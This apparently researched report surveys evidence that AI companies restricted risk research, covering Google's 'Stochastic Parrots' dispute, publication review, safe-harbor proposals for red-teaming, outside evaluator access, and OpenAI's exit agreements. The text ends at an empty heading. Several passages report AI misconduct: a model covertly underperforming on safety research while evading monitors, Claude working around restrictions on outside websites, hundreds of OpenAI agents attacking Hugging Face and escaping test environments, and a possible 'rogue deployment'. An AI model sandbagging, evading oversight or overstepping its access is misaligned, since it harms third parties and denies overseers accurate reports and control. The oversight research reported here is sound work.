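# Evidence on whether AI companies limit outside or internal risk research

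## Google and the "Stochastic Parrots" paper

AI companies control most of what anyone would need to judge how dangerous their systems are: the models, the training data, the test results and access to the people who ran the tests. This lets them limit risk research, meaning the study of the harms or dangers of AI systems by company staff or outsiders. A company can stop its researchers from publishing, forbid outsiders to test its products, require current and former employees to stay silent, or give safety work too few people and too little computing power.

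Evidence that AI companies have limited outside or internal risk research varies in strength. Documents, such as contracts, emails and internal policies, are the strongest. First-hand testimony is weaker, because the people involved often have a grievance or a reputation to defend. Inference from timing is the weakest, as when a researcher criticises an employer and loses the job a week later.

A company can conceal a test result, or it can avoid running the test in the first place. The second practice is a form of what the sociologist Linsey McGoey calls strategic ignorance, which means avoiding, obscuring or making use of unknowns to one's own advantage. It is harder to prove than concealment because there is no result to leak.

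### The paper and the order to withdraw it

Limits on what staff can publish are the easiest to study, because disputes over a paper leave drafts and emails. The best-documented dispute began at Google in September 2020. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything on the ethics of large language models, the text-predicting systems behind today's chatbots. Bender had not, and the two decided to write a paper on the subject together. Mitchell, three other members of the Google team and a graduate student joined them.

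The result, *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots: Can Language Models Be Too Big?*, contained no new experiments. It was a survey of known problems, with 128 references. Bender gave a copy of the draft to reporters, whose summary appeared as MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google*. It covers four main risks:

- Training the models takes a great deal of money and electricity. The authors cited an estimate that one training run of BERT, Google's own model, produced 1,438 pounds of carbon dioxide, nearly as much as a round-trip flight between New York and San Francisco.
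- Developers collect so much text from the web that nobody can check it for racist or sexist language, and people with little internet access barely figure in it.
- Money spent on ever larger models is not going to systems that might actually understand language, or that learn from smaller and better-chosen data.
- Fluent text fools people. A "stochastic parrot" is a statistical mimic that repeats language without grasping it, and readers supply the meaning themselves.

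Google had a commercial stake in large language models because BERT helped run its search engine, but little of the paper's criticism of them was new. Kahn (2020), in *Google’s ouster of a top A.I. researcher*, points out that OpenAI's own paper on GPT-3 had a substantial section on bias and environmental harm and won a best-paper award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference.

Google's managers knew about the draft early. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest chronology. In October, Gebru mentioned the paper to Jeff Dean, the head of Google's research division, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She also told the communications department. On October 7 she put the paper through internal publication review, the company approval researchers need before submitting or releasing a paper. Google approved it a day later,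 according to Vice, and the authors submitted it to a conference.

In late November Megan Kacholia, a vice president two levels above Gebru, summoned her to a video meeting at a few hours' notice. Kacholia told her to retract the paper by November 27, the day after Thanksgiving, or remove her own name and those of her Google colleagues. Kacholia gave Samy Bengio, Gebru's manager, a list of objections to the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. According to Gebru's recollection and her notes from the time, the unnamed reviewers asked for no specific edits. They complained that the paper handled its topics "casually" and was too bleak, and they claimed that Google had engineered all its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

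Gebru wrote a six-page reply and asked how she could revise the paper. On the Monday, Kacholia asked her to confirm that she would either withdraw it or remove the Google employees' names.

On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In one, to Kacholia, she offered to take her name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future research. Otherwise, she would leave once she had time to make sure her team could cope. She sent the other to an internal mailing list for women in Google Brain, the AI lab where she worked. In it she accused the company of "silencing marginalized voices" and told colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity because the documents made no difference.

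Kacholia answered the following night. "The end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects," she wrote, describing parts of the mailing-list message as "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her, but Google has consistently said that she resigned.

### What the emails settle

Two of the emails are public in full. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces Gebru's message to the mailing list and the email Dean sent to staff on December 3.

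Dean told staff that the authors had shared the paper only a day before its deadline, and that Google required two weeks. He also wrote that it "ignored too much relevant research" on making large models more efficient and reducing their bias. In his account, Gebru resigned by saying she would leave if Google did not meet her conditions. Gebru said that the review was irregular and that Google had fired her. She wrote that she had sent the paper to more than 30 researchers for comment and had warned the public relations and policy staff two months earlier. She then received an order to retract it, with feedback through "a privileged and confidential document to HR".

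The dates Vice reported support Dean's claim that the paper was submitted late for review, but Gebru's supporters deny that this was unusual. A group of Google employees published internal figures showing that reviewers finished most reviews just before the deadline and 41 percent after it. Dean also wrote in his email that someone at Google had approved the paper for submission. The order to retract it came about six weeks after that approval, so the missed two-week rule is a poor explanation for the order.

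The complaint about missing literature is harder to dismiss, though it looks out of proportion. MIT Technology Review found that the draft mentioned several efforts to shrink the models and measure their bias. "Stochastic Parrots" argued that these had not gone far enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had only ever checked his own submissions for sensitive material, never for the quality of the literature review. At a staff meeting in February 2021, Dean made the complaint more sharply, objecting to environmental data "off by close to a factor of a hundred", according to a recording Reuters heard. Gebru answered that many of Google's peer institutions had cited the paper. If Dean was right about the number, that was a real error, but researchers usually correct a wrong number in a revision, and Gebru had asked how to make one.

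The email in which Gebru gave Kacholia her conditions is the most important evidence on whether she resigned, but Data Center Dynamics noted at the time that it had not been made public. The two sides largely agree that Gebru said she would leave if Google refused her conditions, on a date still to be agreed. Dean himself wrote that she would "work on an end date". Google refused and then chose the date itself. Vice reported that Bengio knew of no resignation, and that California law treats workers as fired if they announce a leaving date and the employer ends the job immediately. That rule may not fit exactly, since by both accounts Gebru had not yet named a date. Even so, calling her departure a resignation is generous to Google.

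The documents show that Google approved the paper and then ordered it withdrawn, that Dean and Kacholia made that decision (Dean wrote as much), and that Gebru set conditions for staying. They do not show why Google acted as it did. Simonite could not find out exactly who wanted the paper stopped. One employee who knew the review process said that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising. Others suspected a turf war with other teams working on "responsible AI". Google explained its secrecy by saying that managers feared Gebru would spread their feedback around the company. Gebru had also fought with management for two years over its treatment of women and Black employees, and the only misconduct Kacholia named was the mailing-list email. The timing fairly strongly suggests, but does not prove, that Google ended her employment because of what the paper said about language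 models.

The case is also a poor example of strategic ignorance. Gebru and her colleagues had collected findings that were already published, so withdrawing the paper would not have kept Google or anyone else from knowing them. Google did control whether its own researchers could make the criticism under its name.

### Protest, a second dismissal and the "sensitive topics" rules

By December 4, more than 1,400 people, nearly 600 of them Google employees, had signed an open letter of protest, according to Kahn (2020), in *Backlash against Google grows over firing of prominent Black A.I. researcher*. Five days later there were more than 5,300 signatures, over 2,200 of them from Google employees. Sundar Pichai, the chief executive, promised an inquiry. The Ethical AI team then sent management a letter of demands, which Eidelson and Bergen (2020), working from a copy, describe in *Google workers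 escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher*. The team wanted Google to remove Kacholia from its reporting line, apologize, offer Gebru a more senior job, and commit publicly to academic integrity. The team wrote that its research "must be able to contest the company's short-term interests".

In January 2021 Mitchell ran a script over her corporate email to collect evidence of discrimination, and Google locked her out of its systems. It fired her on February 19, citing "exfiltration of confidential business-sensitive documents and private data of other employees" (Axios, *Google fires another AI ethics leader*, 2021). Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and to speak up about Gebru's firing. In both versions, which Kahn sets out in *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group* (2021), she used automated software on company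 email. Her dismissal is weak evidence about limits on research, because many employers would discipline someone for copying colleagues' data, whatever the motive, and nobody outside Google can check how much she took. Also on February 19, Google closed its inquiry into Gebru's exit without releasing the findings, which would have been the best available evidence on the earlier case.

Reuters reporters Paresh Dave and Jeffrey Dastin had published much better evidence about publication review in December 2020. Their story, which ran in Insurance Journal as *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), drew on interviews as well as internal web pages, correspondence and drafts. That year Google had added a "sensitive topics" review to its usual check for trade secrets. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying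 subjects such as face analysis, or categorising people by race, gender or politics. The dozens of sensitive topics included the oil industry, China, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles and any study of bias in Google's own services. Three employees said the policy began in June, months before the Parrots draft existed. Reuters could not determine whether that draft went through the sensitive topics review.

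Reuters found three papers that Google's reviewers had asked authors to soften. One was about systems that recommend videos and other content. A senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", adding that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. The draft had raised "concerns" that such systems can promote disinformation, discriminatory results and political polarisation. In the published version, the authors wrote that the systems can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and no references to Google products remained. In the second paper, on machine translation, the authors toned down a remark about mistakes by Google Translate. In the third, on language models that reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material, the authors cut a discussion of the legal risks after more than 100 emails with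 reviewers. Google declined to comment on the story.

Nicholas Carlini, a Google researcher, made a similar complaint to hundreds of colleagues in February 2021, about a paper that found a model leaking copyrighted content. He wrote that Google's lawyers had made the authors change "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and delete references to Google technology. *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt*, another Reuters story, published by Zee Business, reports Google's response that it had no objection to the subject but had found legal terms used inaccurately, so it edited the paper thoroughly. That could explain removing a word like "breach", but it doesn't explain replacing "concerns".

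These cases are stronger evidence than Gebru's because no one's conduct was in dispute and, for the recommendation paper, reporters could compare a draft with the published text. Google mostly allowed publication but edited the tone, legally risky passages and mentions of its own products. It published all three papers that Reuters described, and Dean counted more than 200 on responsible AI in a single year. Even so, the published recommendation paper would have misled readers about what its authors believed.

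Google's reforms in 2021 addressed some of the anger but little of the substance of the complaints. Dean wrote that Google "could have and should have handled this situation with more sensitivity", and promised to clarify the process for publishing "sensitive" research, according to SouthGATV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021) reports that executives told staff the review procedures would change before July, and that teams had begun trying out a questionnaire to assess projects for risk. Marian Croak, a vice president, took charge of ten teams working on responsible AI. Gebru had asked for a process in which authors know who is judging them, but a Google source told Simonite that the firmer guidance would require more input from lawyers and product teams on projects about sensitive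 or commercial topics.

"Stochastic Parrots" was published anyway, and Google's response drew more attention to it. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper, and a version that listed no Google affiliation went online in early 2021. It credited Mitchell as "Shmargaret Shmitchell." Mitchell said through a lawyer that Google had ordered her name removed. The conference dropped Google as a sponsor, and Bengio left for Apple.

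### Publication review at OpenAI and Google DeepMind since 2024

Later complaints have been quieter and rest mostly on testimony. Miles Brundage left OpenAI in October 2024 after more than six years, most recently as senior adviser on "AGI readiness", meaning how prepared the company and the world were for AI far more capable than today's. The first reason he gave in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* was that he lacked the time and freedom for the research he cared about. So many people reviewed OpenAI's output from so many angles, he wrote, that he found it hard to publish on everything that mattered to him, and "for me the constraints have become too much". He added that some constraints are reasonable in industry, that he had helped write several versions of OpenAI's policy, and that he also wanted to be less biased. He did not name any paper that the company had blocked.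 OpenAI broke up his team and moved its members elsewhere. By then, according to Fortune (2024), around half of the company's safety-focused staff had left.

Brundage's post is credible partly because it is mild. He was not in a dispute with OpenAI, and he recommended working there. The post is good evidence that the company's review process had become a burden on policy research, but very weak evidence that the company was hiding particular dangers.

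At Google DeepMind, the company's main AI lab since 2023, the stated motive for restricting publication was competition. The Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the lab had made it harder to publish, citing seven current and former scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Investing.com's *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025) reports that the new rules included a six-month embargo on certain papers and required several approvals. Some papers were never published, according to ITdaily's *Gemini Above All*. DeepMind replied that it remained committed to advancing research while balancing strategic and competitive interests.

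Delaying a paper on how to build a better model is ordinary commercial secrecy, and some people who worry about AI risk would welcome it. Only the withheld work on models' weaknesses bears on risk research. Scientists told the newspaper that the lab had held back work showing Google's models performing worse than rivals. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* notes that it also held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, which a lab that cared only about its image would have been glad to publish. Whatever the motive, users of either company's models lost information about the models' flaws.

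The most direct accusation since Gebru's is about OpenAI's research on jobs. WIRED reported in December 2025 that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace, and that at least two employees had left over it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* summarises the story. One of those employees was the economist Tom Cunningham, who left in September 2025. His farewell message to colleagues described a tension between doing serious research and acting as a "de facto advocacy arm" for the company, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*. He now works at METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, whose page *Tom Cunningham* lists his earlier research on how people use ChatGPT. OpenAI told WIRED that the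 team does rigorous work on how AI is affecting the economy, including where disruption may arise.

The reporting lines give the complaint some weight. The team's head, the economist Aaron Chatterji, reported to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer, who specializes in political communication. Under Chatterji, the team had recently published a finding that AI saves the average worker 40 to 60 minutes a day. None of this proves that OpenAI shelved a less flattering result, and no draft has surfaced comparable to those Reuters saw at Google. Unnamed sources made Cunningham's phrase public without the full message. There may be no such draft if staff learned which questions led to trouble and stopped asking them, which would be closer to strategic ignorance than to secrecy.

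### Unfavourable findings that companies published

But companies have also paid for a fair amount of research that embarrassed them. Gebru had benefited from such tolerance at Microsoft. In 2018, while she worked there, she and Joy Buolamwini of MIT published evidence that face-analysis services from Microsoft, IBM and others were highly inaccurate for Black women. A Microsoft product manager asked her some questions about it, and the research lab put the press coverage on its homepage.

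The recent examples are more striking because they concern the companies' newest systems. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its GPT-6 Astra model had done worse work on some safety research without saying so. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when it presented the work as research on making models more capable. OpenAI admitted that its monitoring had mostly missed the behaviour and that it had not found the exact cause. It published these findings even though they could hurt its sales of AI for research.

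Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes unintended actions that its Claude models took on real websites outside the company, including some run by US government agencies, during tests and internal work. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

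The two reports show that neither company suppresses every damaging result. It is less clear what else they show, because both companies chose what to disclose and when, and outsiders have no list of the findings they withheld. An account of a model's misbehaviour can also make its developer look vigilant, unlike a forecast of lost jobs or a paragraph about copyright liability.

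## Terms of service, outside testers and the 2024 safe harbor letter

Outsiders depend less on what a company chooses to publish if they can test its models themselves. For most leading models, they need an account and must accept the terms of service to open one. Those terms include a usage policy that prohibits activities such as generating hate speech or bypassing the model's safeguards.

Usage rules are meant to prevent misuse, but a safety test can look exactly like misuse. A researcher testing whether a chatbot will explain how to make a nerve agent has to ask it, as does someone who wants to make one. The two requests may be worded identically, so an automated filter cannot tell them apart. Companies use these filters and human reviewers to find violations, then warn, suspend or ban the account. A researcher who loses an account also loses access for every other project that uses the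 model.

### What the safe harbor paper found

In March 2024 an open letter asked AI companies to protect people who do this kind of testing. The argument behind it is in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024), a paper by 23 authors, most of them academics. Red teaming means testing a system by trying to make it fail or behave harmfully. A safe harbor is a company's promise not to sue, or not to suspend, researchers who test its systems in good faith. The paper compared the published policies of seven companies and found that none offered a full safe harbor.

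| Company | Promise not to sue | Gave users reasons for a block | Offered an appeal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | Security research and, from January 2024, some academic safety research | No | Yes |
| Anthropic | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Meta | Security research only, at its own discretion | No | No |
| Cohere | None, but it allowed stress tests if testers reported harmful outputs | No | No |
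| Google | None | In part | No |
| Inflection | None | In part | Yes |
| Midjourney | None | No | Yes |

"Security research" here means traditional work such as finding a way into someone else's account. It does not cover trying to get a model to produce racist text or instructions for self-harm, though much AI safety testing consists of such attempts. Anthropic and Meta also reserved the right to decide alone whether a tester had acted in good faith, so even security researchers could not be sure of protection.

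Some companies ran researcher access programs, which give approved applicants free credits or deeper access to a model. OpenAI had one, Anthropic had a limited version, and Meta let anyone download Llama 2's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model. Google, Inflection and Midjourney had no such program. The programs often didn't notify applicants they had rejected, and the authors had a "strong impression" that knowing someone at OpenAI helped.

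### Suspensions and fears

The paper says that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended researchers' accounts during public interest research, Midjourney most often. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, so nobody else can check how many suspensions there were or whether they were mistakes.

The exception is Reid Southen, an artist who showed with the writer Gary Marcus that Midjourney's image generator could reproduce copyrighted pictures. Midjourney repeatedly suspended his account without warning, explanation or refund, which soon cost him hundreds of dollars. It also blocked credit cards and email addresses to stop banned users from opening new accounts. Southen is one of the paper's 23 authors, so this is first-hand testimony from someone with a grievance, though he and Marcus had published the findings under their own names.

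Midjourney also added a warning to its terms that it would "come find" users who cost it money by knowingly infringing someone else's intellectual property. Longpre and colleagues read this as a threat against research like Southen's. The quoted clause does not mention research, but a tester who deliberately prompts for a copyrighted character could reasonably worry about it.

The paper cites no lawsuit by an AI company against a safety researcher. Its nearest example comes from the New York Times's copyright suit against OpenAI. In trying to have the suit dismissed, OpenAI alleged that the newspaper's research on its model amounted to hacking. Unlike an academic looking for flaws, the Times was gathering evidence for a case against the company. Two American laws would still give companies grounds to sue testers. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers access to a computer without authorisation,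 and a section of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act covers getting round technical protections.

The evidence for a chilling effect, in which people avoid permitted research or speech because they fear punishment, is weaker. It comes from informal conversations among the authors and their colleagues. They described researchers who waited to see what happened to others before starting, chose milder attacks over dangerous ones, or shared findings only with close contacts. The authors acknowledge that this sample leaves out anyone the terms deterred altogether, which would make them understate the problem. But the people they talked to had an interest in better access, which could make them overstate it.

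There is also much evidence that the terms did not stop research. The paper itself lists dozens of published studies that bypassed the safeguards of commercial models, many by methods the terms prohibited, and it calls OpenAI's enforcement "often lax". The evidence that the terms affected which models researchers studied is more convincing. Most of the work the authors knew of was on OpenAI's models or on Llama 2, which researchers could run on their own machines without risking an account. But researchers also had other reasons to choose these models, since OpenAI's were strong and popular, and Llama 2's weights could be downloaded and examined much more closely.

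### The two commitments

Longpre and colleagues asked companies for two promises. The first, a legal safe harbor, would bar a company from suing or threatening a good-faith researcher who follows its vulnerability disclosure policy, the rules on how to report a flaw and when to publish it. The company would treat the research as authorised access and waive any terms that forbid it. The second, a technical safe harbor, would require the company to make reasonable efforts not to penalise researchers' accounts, to offer a transparent appeal, and to reinstate anyone it had wrongly suspended.

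Suppose a university researcher wants to know whether a chatbot gives out self-harm instructions more readily in Zulu than in English. Under ordinary terms, she sends several hundred translated requests, a filter flags her account, and the company suspends it. Under the paper's proposal, she first registers her name, university, account key, topic and timetable. When the filter flags her, the company looks up her registration and checks that her institution is recognised, that the violations match her stated topic, and that she has followed the disclosure rules. If she passes, she keeps the account. If the company suspends her anyway, she can appeal, ideally to an independent reviewer, with a decision in perhaps 30 days. She reports what she found, keeps the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days, and then publishes. The company cannot sue her over the requests, but it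 can give up only its own claims, so government prosecutors could still charge her if the outputs were themselves illegal, as some images are.

Because a misuser could pose as a researcher, Longpre and colleagues suggest that companies could delegate vetting to universities, nonprofits or the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource, a US government program that gives researchers computing power. Each organisation would be responsible for misuse by the people it approved. The University of Michigan has already played a similar role for researchers who wanted Meta's social media data. Protection would also depend on a researcher's conduct, so an impostor who used the outputs to hurt someone, or ignored the disclosure rules, would lose it.

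Acting after a violation works well for hate speech or copyright, where a company can close the account and little harm is done. It works less well for weapons, because someone who loses legal protection still has the instructions. Vetting in advance is better for weapons, but it favours people affiliated with an institution. Southen, the only suspended researcher the paper identifies, listed no affiliation and would have had trouble with the first question on the company's list. The trade-offs "deserve more empirical analysis", according to the paper.

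### What changed after the letter

OpenAI made the clearest concession before the letter was published. After reading an early draft of the paper, it extended its safe harbor in late January 2024 to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", though the paper still describes the scope as ambiguous.

A year later, *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*, a paper with 34 authors, made similar requests. It called for legal protection for testers, standard reports of flaws, and shared infrastructure for passing those reports on, according to the Knight Institute, a free-speech centre at Columbia University that had long campaigned for a safe harbor for social media researchers. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) makes the same case and points out that bans on "reverse engineering" or "automatic data collection" can deter testers if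 a company reads them broadly. It argues that companies should promise not to sue a researcher unless there is evidence that the researcher broke the company's rules.

Reporting has become easier, at least at OpenAI. In March 2026 the company opened a bug bounty that pays people to report safety and abuse risks that are not conventional security flaws, according to Foxxelabs' *OpenAI Launches First AI Safety Bug Bounty Program Targeting Model Abuse*. It covers problems such as hidden instructions on a web page that hijack an AI agent. The bounty gives testers a place to send findings and a reason to do so, but it is not the same as a promise not to take action against their accounts, and OpenAI still decides which kinds of reports it wants.

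### Access by invitation

The safe harbor is for people who have no agreement with the company. Invited evaluators accept the company's conditions and can get much more access than an ordinary account offers, including unreleased models and the raw chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). OpenAI says outside assessments give it "additional protections against self-confirmation", and it has described its confidentiality and publication terms.

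METR, the nonprofit that Cunningham joined after OpenAI, has worked under several versions of such terms. In October 2025 it published a review of how OpenAI had tested gpt-oss-120b, a model whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI had retrained the model to be harmful, to see whether an attacker could make it dangerous in biology, chemistry or hacking. METR did the review under a non-disclosure agreement and needed OpenAI's approval for the published text. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days. The review did not cover whether OpenAI should release the weights at all.

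METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI reported adopting nine. OpenAI carried out five of the six that METR called urgent and only partly met the sixth, which asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model is highly dangerous. OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" but did not share them. METR says the approval process changed none of its conclusions and led to one material edit. OpenAI asked it to remove a comparison between the published paper and an earlier, confidential draft. The edit may have been harmless, but it was in METR's discussion of the one urgent recommendation that OpenAI had only partly met.

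The same condition applied when METR (2026) evaluated another OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, in June under a standard non-disclosure agreement. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post, though a communications department has no obvious expertise in what is dangerous to reveal.

METR had broader terms for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought. METR wrote a private report for each company, which could then approve what non-public evidence went into the public report, according to backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*. METR states at the start of the public report that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Readers have to take METR's word for this, but METR knows what the companies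 removed, and a false statement would damage its reputation.

The four companies also allowed METR to publish an unwelcome conclusion. As METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises it, AI agents at work inside the companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which they would run without human knowledge. Its publication is evidence against the view that companies invite evaluators only to get favourable findings.

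### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, about 700 of OpenAI's AI agents, which were supposed to be working separately on a hacking test, took part in a multi-day attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI let three outsiders investigate, two from METR and one, Ryan Greenblatt, from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the terms of the investigation in unusual detail.

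- The investigators spent six days on site. OpenAI first agreed to two, then invited them back twice after they raised questions about the data.
- OpenAI set the period, June 26 to July 13. The two sides agreed on seven questions about the agents' behaviour, one of which OpenAI had asked for.
- OpenAI supplied about 1,300 transcripts of the agents' work. The investigators had started with about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could not run the internal model responsible for most of the attack, which OpenAI had shut down.
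- OpenAI could redact any non-public information apart from the general scope and terms of the work. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, where the private version of the report had more than 100.
- METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth roughly $400,000.

METR called the exercise "an excellent precedent" and thanked OpenAI for being forthcoming. Greenblatt (2026) repeated the praise in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. OpenAI gave the investigators a much larger set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps, which supports their praise.

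The investigation's main weakness was its limited scope. The investigators could not examine whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern, how the behaviour had arisen in training, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, or whether its planned fixes were adequate. OpenAI had said publicly that its agents were using unauthorised message boards in training from May and that they went on compromising its own systems after July 13, but both fell outside the period the investigation covered. US Senator Blumenthal (2026) wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that he was troubled by reports that the company had "restricted independent auditing of these failures".

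OpenAI had reasons for its dates. The period began when a model first gained administrator access to the software the agents later misused, and it ended with the last meaningful attack on Hugging Face. METR's own analysis supported the end date. OpenAI was not hiding the earlier and later events, since it had described them itself at a security conference. But the public has only OpenAI's account of the causes of the attack and the quality of the response, the two things that matter most for preventing another attack.

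METR also wrote that it had been aware that the investigation might discourage AI developers from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and that this "impacted judgment calls" in drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its conclusions. This is better evidence of a chilling effect than most of what the safe harbor paper could offer, because the people affected described it in print, about a particular report. OpenAI did not have to threaten anyone to have this effect, because an evaluator that needs future invitations already has a reason to be careful.

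### Altman's promise and the Commission's powers

Letting outside evaluators work inside the companies for longer might reduce that dependence. On September 12, 2026, after Anthropic had made a similar pledge, Altman promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to OpenAI's internal systems. Apollo Research tests whether models deceive their developers. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomed the pledges but warned that they might "not amount to much" if companies gave evaluators too little access or ignored their findings.

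On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as the first assessors. Transluce, a nonprofit that studies model behaviour, will have access to a handful of models for six weeks from early December. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that this is "not comparable" to employee-like access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff and decides whether to grant requests for more access. Transluce can publish which requests OpenAI refused, but not results about models that exist only inside the company. Its unredacted findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

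Apollo got a longer stay, with six people for four months. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the terms, which let OpenAI ask for confidential material to be cut but not "simply because a finding is unfavorable". Apollo cannot publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Contact with employees is a sensitive matter at OpenAI, which in 2026 dismissed staff who had worked with METR. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, the founder of the research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects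 to deepen the relationships.

By early December Apollo was in open dispute with OpenAI. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, wrote that OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". OpenAI called this a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Researchers at Nightingale thought the limits could leave Apollo without a definitive finding (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Without the full agreement, it is hard to say who is right about the scope. But no employee works under these conditions, so OpenAI has not yet kept Altman's promise. Mowshowitz agrees, though he welcomes the voluntary program. Outsiders learned of the dispute within weeks because Apollo had secured the right to explain the limits of its work in public.

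Since August 2, 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models without the provider's invitation, restrict their sale, and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, The Next Web reported that month. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported on December 4 that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as that month, after both disclosed that their agents had broken out of test environments. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers such tests. If they are right, the Commission can examine the models that companies sell, but perhaps not models like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, an internal model that OpenAI says it never intended to release.

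## OpenAI's exit agreements and the "Right to Warn" letter

Evaluators such as Apollo negotiate what they may say before they start work, but OpenAI used to give employees their terms when they left. By then, much of what they had earned was vested equity that OpenAI still controlled. To be sure of keeping it, they had to promise never to criticise the company.

OpenAI's exit agreements became public on May 17, 2024, days after the two leaders of its team for controlling future superhuman AI resigned. Piper (2024), in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*, attributed former employees' long silence to an exit agreement she had seen. It included a non-disclosure agreement, which forbids revealing certain information, and a non-disparagement clause, which forbids criticising the company. Bullock and Arnold (2025), in *Protecting AI Whistleblowers*, point out that such a clause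 rules out even criticism based on publicly known facts.

### How the exit papers worked

OpenAI's leverage over departing employees came from their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. Equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Because OpenAI is private, holders could not sell their units on a stock market and had to wait for a tender offer, when the company lets current and former staff sell.

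Piper's second article for Vox, on May 22, drew on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. They show how the process worked:

1. Under the founding documents of the company that handled OpenAI's equity, a leaver's vested units vanished unless the leaver signed a general release, giving up legal claims against OpenAI, within 60 days.
2. OpenAI sent the leaver a release that also contained the lifelong ban on criticism. In return the leaver kept the equity already earned, and got nothing new. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the offer expired after seven days.
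3. The agreement forbade signers to mention that it existed. Breaking it could cost them the equity too.
4. When one man refused to sign and found a lawyer, OpenAI changed the threat. It told him that without a signature he could not take part in future tender offers. He would still own the units but might never be able to sell them.

Another employee asked for two more weeks to read the papers. An OpenAI representative replied that not signing "could impact your equity" and that "we're just doing things by the book". Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Piper that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". The founding documents also let OpenAI reduce a dismissed employee's vested equity to zero at its "sole and absolute discretion", so current employees risked losing theirs too.

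Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, left OpenAI because he had lost confidence that it would behave responsibly as it approached AGI. He had nearly $2 million in vested equity, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*. If he signed the exit agreement, he could keep the equity and hope to sell it, but he could never publicly give his reason for leaving or explain why he was not giving it. If he refused, he could criticise the company within the limits of ordinary confidentiality, but the exit papers said he would lose all his vested equity. If he signed and spoke out later, the breach would also put his equity at risk.

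He refused to sign. Piper wrote in her first article that he had to surrender the money, but OpenAI's later assurances covered people who had not signed, so by the company's account he never lost it. He could not have known this when he refused. According to Vox, most of the others signed.

### What OpenAI's leaders knew

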